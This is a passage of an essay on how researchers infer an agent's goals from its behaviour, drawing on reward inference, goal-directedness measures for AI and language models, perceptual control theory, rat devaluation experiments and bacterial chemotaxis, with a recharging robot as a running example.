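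This recovers the whole reward function apart from its units, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. But the agent must act optimally in every environment and keep the same rewards throughout, and the experimenter must see its complete policy. Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze still got some square wrong by more than 5 on average, half the largest reward. With several mazes, the experimenter can pick each one to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They proved that this simple strategy is nearly as good as any other, though it may need somewhat more experiments.

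### Separating goals from mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, and often nobody knows how rational they are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes such an agent as a reward function R paired with a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and clumsiness. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

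Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function R, because a planner could produce the observed behaviour π whatever reward function it is given. A robot that always drives to its charger could want nothing and have this behaviour built in. It could also be perfectly rational and value each of its movements for its own sake. It could even hate being charged and always choose the worst available action by its own standards.

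Occam's razor does not rule out these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program for any pair that fits can be turned into a program for the policy by adding the short step of applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The built-in behaviour and the love of one's own movements are almost as simple as a fitting pair can be, because their programs need only the policy and a few more instructions.

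A realistic explanation probably requires a longer program, because it must also separate what the agent wants from its mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers people have just seen, such as the last digits of their social security number, bias their bids for goods. A realistic account would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that does with −R exactly what p does with R, and this second description is hardly any longer. For example, a robot that seeks charging could instead be described as having the goal to avoid being charged and a planner that works against that goal. Its behaviour would fit both descriptions in every maze Amin and Singh could build.

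The result about simple but absurd pairs holds for any programming language in which reversing a reward function and similar operations are short, which includes most ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex, and support this with looser arguments, such as that judgements of rationality vary between cultures. The practical stakes are high if an AI system is to serve whatever goal it infers, because with no assumptions about the planner, any policy the system follows could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

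People nevertheless often agree about what someone wants and where they made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. For a robot, these assumptions can be modest. If a robot keeps reaching its charger, someone who has checked that its steering works has good reason to reject the idea that it is trying to avoid the charger.

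### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) assume that an agent pursues its goal with some success but is otherwise as random as possible. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it has a certain goal. MEG formalises Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction.

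A researcher first picks a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, much as a reward function does. For every level of success the system could achieve, the researcher then finds the policy that reaches that level with the most *entropy*, or unpredictability. This gives a set of model policies from very poor to perfect. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best of them, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

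MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m is a model policy, D is a decision, O is what the system observes when it decides, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The unit is the *nat* (about 1.44 bits) if the logarithms are natural.

Take a robot that chooses once between a charger and an empty corner, with the charger on its left or its right at random. The utility is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for the corner. There is then one model policy for each probability q of choosing the charger. If the robot chooses the charger a fraction p of the time, wherever it is, the best prediction comes from q = p, and the formula becomes

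MEG = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) + log 2

| Trips to the charger | Accuracy of the best model policy | Accuracy of guessing | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.33 | −0.69 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A robot that never chose the charger would also score 0.69, because the goal of avoiding the charger predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such scores a negative sign. A robot that always turned left would score zero. Its movements are entirely predictable, but it reaches the charger only half the time, so the goal of charging does not help predict them.

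Now suppose the charger always has a lamp on it. "Seek light" and "seek charge" then assign the same value to every outcome, so they get the same score, however many trips the robot makes. Telling them apart requires putting the lamp in the corner on some trips. If the lamp is on the charger half the time and the robot always follows the lamp, it scores 0.69 for light and 0 for charge. If the lamp is on the charger 90% of the time, the same robot scores 0.37 for charge, so it looks like a charge-seeker that occasionally makes mistakes, although charge has no effect on where it goes.

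Recording an internal signal, such as battery level, can also help an observer identify a goal that can't be inferred from destinations alone. Suppose a robot goes to the charger when its battery is low and to the corner when its battery is full, and each happens on half its trips. The goal "reach the charger" scores 0, but a utility function that values the charger when the battery is low and the corner when it is full scores the maximum, 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues allow such a function by letting utility depend on what the system observes as well as on what it brings about.

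They also proved that if the robot's decisions affect how long it keeps running only through the battery, its score for charge must be at least as high as its score for survival. In such a case, the measure can never favour survival over charge as the robot's goal, even if the designer wrote survival into its code as the final goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward it. As expected, the score fell as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because a larger target is easier to reach by luck. But when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest squares of the target, so an observer who did not know the true goal would have thought the goal was to reach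 only those squares.

The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system with fixed responses is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. A system that is pursuing something nobody thought to measure may score low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean the system has no goal. A log alone is not enough to calculate the score, since the researcher must be able to run other policies in the same environment.

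### Agents and devices

A robot can score highly for seeking its charger even if a simpler description of its behaviour mentions no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares descriptions that use goals with descriptions that do not. It treats a *device* as a rule that links inputs to outputs. It describes an *agent* by what it tries to maximise, and assumes that the agent usually takes the best action for that purpose.

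Each kind of description assigns a probability to the system's recorded outputs, given its inputs. Call these M_d for devices and M_g for agents, each averaged over all the devices or goals under consideration. If both kinds are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices respond only to their last move and to what is in front of them, which still allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device description by a factor of hundreds of millions. It also favoured the device description when the triangle followed the walls, which people might describe as wanting to avoid them. When the triangle went straight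 to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent description by nearly a thousand to one. It favoured the agent description again when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, because a simple reactive rule could hardly have got there.

In another test, the triangle seemed to change its mind, giving up one balloon for another. Describing it as a device fitted this behaviour better than describing it as an agent with a single goal. But once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description fitted much better. When the triangle moved randomly, neither description fitted well. The calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device, which means only that the device description fitted less badly than the agent description.

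The comparison does not depend on whether the system plans ahead. One of the networks in the Go-playing program AlphaGo picks moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat borderline, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A vacuum cleaner that always drives forward to a dock in the same spot is similarly borderline. If it still reaches the dock after someone moves the furniture, it is a better candidate for an agent, because a list of reactions would grow with each new layout while the goal stayed the same.

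The result depends on which candidates the observer chooses. If the list of goals had included "keep going round this loop", the observer might have classified the circling triangle as an agent. A more general set of devices would make agents harder to distinguish from devices. If the set included every possible computer program, some devices would themselves contain a planner and a goal, and the agent description's advantage could never exceed the length of the code needed for that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the observer could also penalise programs for long running times.

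*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, so the length of the record is not a problem. The observer then looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a signal of success, in which the system's behaviour would be the best way to succeed at least once. The teleo-environment represents both the system's supposed beliefs and its goal. It need not match the real surroundings, so a robot circling an empty room could be looking for a dock it believes is there.

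McGregor and colleagues showed that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If success never depends on what the system does, for instance, any behaviour is optimal. A stricter condition is that the system's behaviour must be the only optimal one under some interpretation. A system meets this condition if, and only if, its behaviour involves no chance. This doesn't distinguish agents from other systems either, since a clockwork toy qualifies and a clever robot that sometimes tosses a coin does not. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that one system can have several interpretations, because they regard the intentional stance as a choice and not as the discovery of a property.

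This account constrains how the attributed beliefs change. If an interpretation fits now, an updated version will fit after the next input, but the beliefs must be updated as if the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. This makes sense for a robot that can't detect whether it has docked. It should act as if it has not, because only then can its next move make a difference. With limited memory, the updated interpretation may no longer fit.

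### Willingness and capability

A robot that often misses its dock may have a weak interest in charging or a bad wheel. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this general criticism of behavioural measures, that repeated failure can come from a lack of ability and not from the lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal:

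GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the same abilities − random result)

The score compares a system's average result with the average expected from chance and the average it could reach by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 15 cm. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

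Everitt and colleagues first tested each of a model's abilities separately. In one test, the model estimated a block's height after measuring it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. The researchers added the errors in these estimates to the true block heights in the tower task, then simulated a model that picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They did the same for tasks in which a model had to think of different ways to divide the blocks into two equal towers, or build its chosen towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

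The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even with at most five blocks. All eight took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

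Goal-directedness differed from task success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain why their measuring declined. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

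The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. With some exceptions, the order also matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is limited because all the tasks involved blocks and the models are now old.

The method also works only if small tasks require less motivation than large ones. If a model doesn't try hard on the small tasks either, the method will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score shows only that the model weakly pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while pursuing something else.

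### Goals that are out of reach or too finely specified

MacDermott and colleagues illustrated their measure with a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, change the example to show where behavioural measures fail. They first remove the cheese, so no route is better than any other and a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every choice is again optimal, and they argue that whether the mouse is seeking the black hole depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

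MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed for that goal. But this is the right result if the score measures evidence. Watching a robot in a house without a dock reveals little about whether docking is its goal, and an observer can fix this by putting the dock back. The black hole is a harder case because nobody can vary a truly unavoidable outcome, but then claiming that the mouse is seeking it doesn't change any prediction.

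Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now or only to claim the cheese for later. Researchers can test any one of these distinctions, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but they can always add another condition to the goal. The same applies to a robot that might want electricity, this particular dock, or a full battery by morning. No finite set of trials can identify its goal exactly, but trials can rule out many candidates. An owner who wants to know whether the robot will use a new dock does not need to settle every other distinction.

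Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a second mouse in the maze. If both want the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Two robots sharing a charging dock would raise the same difficulty. A robot that waits in the corner with a low battery might not have charging as a goal, or it might expect the other to reach the dock first.

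Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This describes MEG fairly, but it does not make MEG's scores arbitrary. Once a researcher has chosen the outcomes and put the lamp and the charger in different places, the robot's movements determine the scores. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings, but they would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents, without assuming that each agent has a goal inside it.

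Dennett's critics doubted that success in predicting past behaviour carries over to new situations, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the circumstances in which they measured it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derived bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone.

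## Experiments that disturb the system to find what it controls

An experimenter who can interfere with a system can create conditions in which two possible goals would lead to different behaviour. The physicist and engineer William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, set out a test for finding a controlled variable, the quantity a feedback loop holds near its reference value. The experimenter disturbs something the system may be keeping steady and sees whether the system counteracts the disturbance. Psychologists who study rats instead spoil a food that the rat has learned to work for, or give it the food free, and see whether it keeps working. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same animal.

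### The test for the controlled variable

For a robot that recharges itself, the test would go roughly like this:

1. *Guess a variable.* Perhaps the robot keeps its battery reading at or above 30%.
2. *Disturb it* by an amount the robot could make up. The robot normally uses 10 percentage points an hour, and a small heater hidden in its casing uses another 10.
3. *Predict the change if nothing opposed the disturbance.* The robot normally starts full and charges every seven hours. If it kept to that schedule with the heater on, it would run flat after five.
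4. *Compare this with what happens.* If the robot now returns every three and a half hours and the reading still never drops below 30%, something has cancelled the extra drain.
5. *Check the cause.* The robot must be making the extra trips itself, and it must sense the variable. If the experimenter disconnects the gauge, the control should break down.
6. *Try rival variables.* The heater also warms the casing, so a robot that docks whenever it gets hot could have passed. The experimenter should repeat the trial with a drain that gives off its heat somewhere else.

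If the reading falls by the full predicted amount, the experimenter drops the guess and makes another. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, describes this step.

The prediction in the third step is easy to get wrong because some variables stay steady without being controlled. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, gives the example of a ball anchored to a pedestal, which no push moves even though nothing is acting to keep it there. A variable that the disturbance cannot reach also stays steady. Joslyn's definition excludes both cases because it requires that the surroundings can affect a controlled variable. An experimenter can check this by switching the system off and seeing whether the disturbance then has its full effect.

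Disturbances that affect only one candidate goal are harder to find with people. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter that explains Powers's ideas, gives the example of a Mr. Smith walking down the street. If he is out for exercise, he should refuse a lift. If he is going to buy a newspaper, he should turn round when he hears that the corner shop has sold out but a machine in the other direction still has papers. But he might refuse the lift because he distrusts strangers, or accept it out of politeness. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that he is out for exercise, and the experimenter would need several disturbances that have little in common except their effect on exercise.

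### Why a controlled variable hardly moves

The size of the effect follows from a little algebra. Let p be the variable as the system senses it, r the reference value and d the disturbance. The gain G is the amount of output the system produces for each unit of error. Then

output = G(r − p)

p = output + d

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = Gr − Gp + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

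p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

With G = 19, a disturbance of 10 moves p by only 10/20, or 0.5, because the output changes by −9.5 and cancels the rest. With G = 1, the same disturbance moves p by 5, and with G = 0, when there is no loop, it moves p by 10. The cancellation is never complete, because some error has to remain to produce the output.

These equations describe where the loop settles. They give the wrong result if the system responds in full to each reading before it takes the next. With r = 0, a disturbance of 10 produces an output of −190, which moves p to −180, which produces an output of 3,420, and so on. Powers showed that slowing the output prevents this. If the output moves only a twentieth of the way toward its calculated value at each step, it reaches −9.5 in the first step, and p stays at 0.5. Muscles and motors take time to move, which has much the same effect.

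When a system controls something well, a log of its behaviour can mislead an analyst who has no other evidence. A car's cruise control senses only speed, but on a hilly road the log would show the throttle closely following the slope and having almost no relation to the speed, which hardly changes. An analyst looking for the strongest correlation with the behaviour would pick the slope and discard the speed.

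### Holding a cursor steady

Powers found this pattern in people. A practised subject moved a handle to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots, while a computer added a slowly changing random disturbance to the bar's position. The subject could see the bar but not the disturbance. The bar strayed by only about 2% of the full scale. The handle's movements were a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation usually above 0.99. The bar's position correlated with the handle's movements and with the disturbance at less than 0.1. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30, so about 3% of each disturbance still affected the bar's position.

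He then changed how the handle moved the bar, so that the same movement had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. The subjects adjusted their hand movements to compensate, and most noticed nothing. Their movements therefore reflected the properties of the apparatus and showed very little about the subjects, except that they were holding the bar still. Powers used the term "behavioral illusion" for mistaking such a pattern for a law about the organism.

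The test itself is clearest in a version with four bars side by side, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. The subject chose one bar and held it steady. For each bar, Powers calculated how much it would wander if the hand's movements had nothing to do with that bar's disturbance, and compared this with how much it did wander:

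S = 1 − √(predicted variance / observed variance)

A bar that moves as much as predicted has an S of zero. For the chosen bar, S was typically between −4 and −9, meaning its spread was between a fifth and a tenth of the prediction. For the other bars, S was close to zero in ten-minute runs, though in short runs it could be anywhere from −1 to +1. The subject lost control of the chosen bar when a strip of cardboard covered it, but covering the other bars made no difference.

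Subjects could also control something less obvious, such as the difference in height between two bars, keeping them level with each other while both moved up and down. Powers listed 16 possibilities, and subjects could use the handle to control only one at a time. An experimenter who tested each bar separately would probably miss a goal like this. If the disturbances are equally strong, each of the two level bars has an S of only about −0.7, which an uncontrolled bar can reach by chance in a short run. The difference between the two bars would easily pass the test, but the experimenter would have to think of testing it.

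*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) showed how hard it is to think of the right variable. Viewers watched a 32-second video in which two people hold pens in the opposite loops of a knotted rubber band, over a whiteboard. The person on the left has been told to keep the knot over a dot, while the person on the right moves about and disturbs the knot. Both pens leave a trail. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out the instruction, and many thought the person on the left had been told to draw something.

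In a second study, conducted online, the introduction mentioned the knot, and 26 of the 203 people who were new to the video gave the right answer. In a third study, telling people to watch the knot did not help much either. Of the 40 viewers given this instruction, 5 were right, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen.

Willett and colleagues knew the right answer because they knew the instruction, so the finding does not depend on any theory of behaviour. Viewers could see both the disturbance and the opposition to it in the video, but they did not guess the right answer. When the online viewers heard the answer and watched again, 68% rated it as very likely to be correct.

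### Four interventions on a charging robot

Suppose a robot usually returns to a dock that has a lamp on it and a charger inside, and that it can recognise the lamp by its light and the charger by its shape. The robot may be seeking light, keeping its gauge reading high, or keeping its actual charge high. An experimenter can test these possibilities with four interventions.

| Intervention | Seek light | Keep the gauge reading up | Keep the charge up |
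|---|---|---|---|
| Move the lamp away from the charger | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the charger | Goes to the charger |
| Cut the current but leave the lamp lit | Stays at the dock | Leaves to look for another charger | Leaves to look for another charger |
| Make the gauge read low when the battery is full | No change | Goes to the charger and stays | Carries on, if it can detect the charge in some other way |
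| Charge the battery secretly, with the gauge working | No change | Puts off its next trip | Puts off its next trip |

Every row separates light from at least one of the other two, but three of the four don't separate the gauge reading from the charge. When the gauge works, anything that changes the charge also changes the reading. Secretly charging the robot therefore can't show whether its goal is the charge or the reading, because both rise together. To separate them, the experimenter would also have to hold the gauge at its old reading, which would then be falsely low.

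A false gauge also gives a measurable result. Suppose the robot normally docks at 30% charge and the experimenter makes the gauge read 10 points too low. If the robot is controlling the reading, it will still dock when the gauge shows 30%, but the true charge will be 40%. If it is controlling the charge itself, it will dock at a true 30%, when the gauge shows 20%.

The robot can control its charge, rather than the gauge reading, only if it has some other evidence of the charge, such as a count of the current flowing in and out. Powers insisted that a control system controls what it senses, and a robot that senses only the gauge cannot respond to a charge the gauge doesn't show. For such a robot, "keep the charge up" describes what the loop achieves while the gauge is accurate, and is not a rival hypothesis about which variable the robot controls.

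How a robot responds to evidence that its gauge is faulty can help show whether it seeks charge or only a high reading. A driver with a broken fuel gauge may stop to fill a full tank, but once she discovers the fault, she ignores the gauge and counts the miles, which suggests that she wanted fuel rather than a particular reading. Similarly, if a robot's gauge wrongly read low and the robot stopped relying on it when the charger stopped supplying current, there would be fairly good grounds for saying that it seeks charge. If it instead sat at the dock for a week with a full battery, one could still say that it wanted charge and persistently believed it had none. But that explanation predicts nothing beyond what the simpler one, "it keeps the reading up", predicts.

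Stopping after one intervention is risky because the true rule may combine two of the hypotheses. A robot that seeks light only when its gauge is low would follow the lamp in the first trial and stay at the dead dock in the second, like a light-seeker. It would go to the dock in the third trial and delay its trip in the fourth, like a robot that keeps its gauge reading up. Walter designed his tortoise to work roughly this way, with the amplifier's falling gain in place of a gauge.

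### Objections to perceptual control theory

The test is part of a larger theory, *perceptual control theory*, which holds that organisms act to control their perceptions. One can accept the test without accepting the rest of the theory. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains that control systems in the brain form a hierarchy, with eleven levels in humans, in which higher systems act by setting the reference values of lower ones. For example, Mr. Smith buys a newspaper to check share prices, which he does to build up his savings, which he does to retire at sixty.

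Engineering psychologists were sceptical early on. In 1961 Alphonse Chapanis called the feedback model a "greatly oversimplified" description of a few restricted aspects of human behaviour, and preferred to call it an analogy. Powers replied that the analogy ran the other way, because people had always controlled things and the engineers of the 1930s had to study them to build machines that could take over. This explains well why the model suits steering and tracking, but it doesn't show that the model suits everything else people do. Powers's own experiments were all tracking tasks with a handle and a screen.

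The theory also implies goals where most people would not see any. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honeybees, repeats the theory's account of the knee jerk. The doctor's tap stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts to oppose the stretch, so the muscle's length is a controlled variable. Nagel had used the same reflex as an example of something hardly anyone would say has a goal. The disagreement is mostly about the word "goal", since both sides could accept that a loop regulates the muscle's length. But the example shows that the test is easy to pass, and that being told a knee has a goal tells us much less than being told Mr. Smith has one.

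The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke argued in 2003 that people often create gaps between where they are and where they want to be. A runner who reaches her target time sets a harder one, which is odd for a system that exists to remove such gaps. Defenders of the theory can answer that a higher loop, perhaps one that controls how good a runner she is, raised the lower loop's reference value. That may be true, but the same answer could be given for any change of goal, so it is informative only if someone also disturbs the supposed higher variable and finds that the runner counteracts the disturbance.

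The theory makes a much more exact prediction about rats that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat gets one pellet for every n presses and controls the rate at which pellets arrive, keeping it at q a minute. If an experimenter adds f free pellets a minute, the rat should press n(q − f) times a minute. A rat that keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute should press 20 times a minute when each pellet takes 10 presses, and 40 times when each takes 20. If each pellet takes 10 presses and the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should press 10 times a minute, and with two free pellets a minute it should stop. Powers cited earlier feeding research in support.

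Rats press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and they generally press less when they also get free food. But animals usually don't hold their intake constant. It falls as the number of presses per pellet rises, and when that number is very high, they press less as well. Glen Jensen reported in 1963 that rats kept pressing for some of their food even with a dish of the same pellets in the cage. Either the rate of food is not quite what rats control, or they control it loosely and care about other things too.

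### Devaluing an outcome

Psychologists who study learning also questioned why the rat presses the lever. It may press because it expects food, or because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. In either case, the rat would press at the same rate and eat what it earned.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these possibilities in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or a mixed food, while the other kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did. They then made one food unpleasant by giving the rats an injection that made them ill after eating it. Some rats were made ill after the food they had worked for, and the others after the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came.

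The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the final test that pressing led to bad food, because pressing produced no food then. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. Psychologists call the procedure *outcome devaluation*, and they count an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to such a change in the value of its outcome.

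Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla strengthened the case in 1985 by teaching each rat two actions that earned two different foods. After they devalued one food, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and more of the other. A general loss of appetite or energy would have reduced both actions.

Not all pressing is sensitive to devaluation. In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed less for a devalued food after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 they pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Researchers call such an action a *habit*. Dickinson, Adams and a colleague found in 1983 that rats were sensitive to devaluation when food depended on the number of presses, but not when it depended mainly on the time since the last pellet. Extra pressing earns more food under the first schedule but very little under the second, so rats on the second have less opportunity to notice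 that pressing has any effect.

Habit is harder to establish than goal-directedness because the evidence for it is the absence of a difference. The rats might have failed to connect the illness with the food, or the test might have been too coarse to detect a difference. Experimenters check for the first problem by seeing whether the rats refuse the pellets when given them. Long training produces habits less reliably in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to do so in 2018.

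Experiments on rats provide better evidence that habits and goal-directed actions depend on different parts of the brain. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine damaged the dorsolateral striatum in rats and found that the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after training that made intact rats insensitive. The same lever press can therefore come from different subsystems, and someone watching an intact rat could not tell which one produced it.

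Hunger does not always make rats work harder for a food. In 1992 Balleine trained rats to work for a food while they were well fed, then tested them hungry, again without delivering any food. They worked harder only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. A stronger internal need therefore does not always make an outcome more valuable to the animal, which complicates inferring a goal from the need.

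### Breaking the link between action and outcome

An experimenter can also make the action pointless while leaving the food as attractive as ever, which is called *contingency degradation*. In 1980 Lynn Hammond gave thirsty rats water with some probability each second, and set that probability separately for seconds with and without a lever press. At first the rats could get water only by pressing. Hammond then raised the probability for seconds without a press until the two were equal. The rats pressed less, even though pressing was still followed by water as often as before. If reward simply strengthened whatever came before it, there would be no obvious reason for them to press less.

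But free water also quenches thirst. To control for this kind of effect, Balleine and Dickinson (1998) trained rats to earn two foods with two different actions, then gave them one of the foods free. The rats reduced the action that earned the free food more than they reduced the other. Both actions competed with the same amount of free food, so fullness cannot explain the difference.

The control account also predicts that free food reduces pressing, so this result does not quite refute it. If the rat controlled each food separately, a free supply of one would satisfy the demand for that one only. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the free food stops. A rat that pressed less because it had enough food should start again as soon as the supply falls short, whereas one that has learned that pressing makes no difference should be slower to resume, even though it wants the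 food just as much.

### Where the methods disagree

A thermostat passes Powers's test. But if the cable between the thermostat and the heater is cut, the room gets colder, the error grows, and the thermostat keeps signalling for heat as long as it has power. A rat, by contrast, eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer does anything. For Dickinson and Balleine, a goal-directed action depends on both knowing what the action causes and wanting the result. A thermostat doesn't meet the first condition, because it has no representation of what the heater does.

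The opposite case is the well-trained rat that presses a lever for a food it will not eat. By the standard of the devaluation experiments, its pressing is a habit and has no goal. Yet if someone made the lever a little stiffer, the rat would presumably push harder until the lever went down. On the control account, it would still be controlling the movement of the lever, though no longer the supply of food. The two methods examine different variables here, so their results don't contradict each other. The devaluation test shows that food is not the goal of the press, but it leaves open whether a more immediate result, such as the lever going down, is the goal.

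The control test is more direct evidence of a goal in the broad sense that biologists and engineers use, in which a thermostat has a goal. Devaluation is better evidence of a goal in Woodfield's narrower sense, an inner state that represents the outcome and helps to cause the action. An owner could test for the difference in the charging robot by letting it discover, while already parked at a particular dock, that the dock now damages its battery. The owner would then carry it to another room, switch off the dock's current and wait for the gauge to run low. A robot with a fixed docking routine would drive straight back to the dock, even if it had kept its reading above 30% for years.

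## Energy signals in bacteria and mammals

Biologists have tested bacteria and mice in many of the ways an experimenter could test the charging robot. They have offered bacteria chemicals that resemble food but supply no energy, which is like moving the lamp away from the charger. They have injected well-fed mice with a hunger hormone, which is like making the gauge read low, and have used light to switch on the brain cells that respond to hunger. These experiments show that an organism can depend on energy, find it reliably and have an internal signal related to it, even when something other than its energy level guides its movements.

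### Swimming toward sugar that is not food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It alternates between *runs*, when it moves in a fairly straight line, and *tumbles*, which leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so on average it drifts toward better conditions, even though it cannot aim at food. Biologists call such movement toward or away from chemicals *chemotaxis*.

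Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, explains the mechanism. When an attractant binds to receptors in the cell's membrane, an enzyme called CheA becomes less active. CheA produces the signal that makes the flagella reverse and the cell tumble, so when CheA is less active, the cell keeps swimming forward. A slower chemical change to the receptors then returns CheA to its earlier activity. The lag of about four seconds between the two steps acts as a short memory. The cell therefore responds to whether the attractant's concentration has risen in the last few seconds, and hardly at all to how high it is.

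Before the late 1960s, many biologists assumed that bacteria respond to the benefit they get from a chemical. On this view, sugar gives a cell more energy, and the extra energy changes how it swims. Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, had a demonstration that fitted this idea well, but it would have looked the same if the cells were responding to the chemical itself. The National Academy of Sciences' *Julius Adler* (2025), a memoir by his former student Gerald Hazelbauer, describes how Adler placed cells in the centre of a plate of soft jelly containing food. The cells ate the food around them, which left more food farther out, and they followed this gradient outward in an expanding ring.

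In 1969 Adler separated the two. He tested chemicals that resemble the sugar galactose but that *E. coli* cannot metabolise, meaning that it cannot break them down for energy or materials. He also used mutants that could not metabolise an attractant or even concentrate it inside the cell. They swam toward it anyway. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list five findings from his paper:

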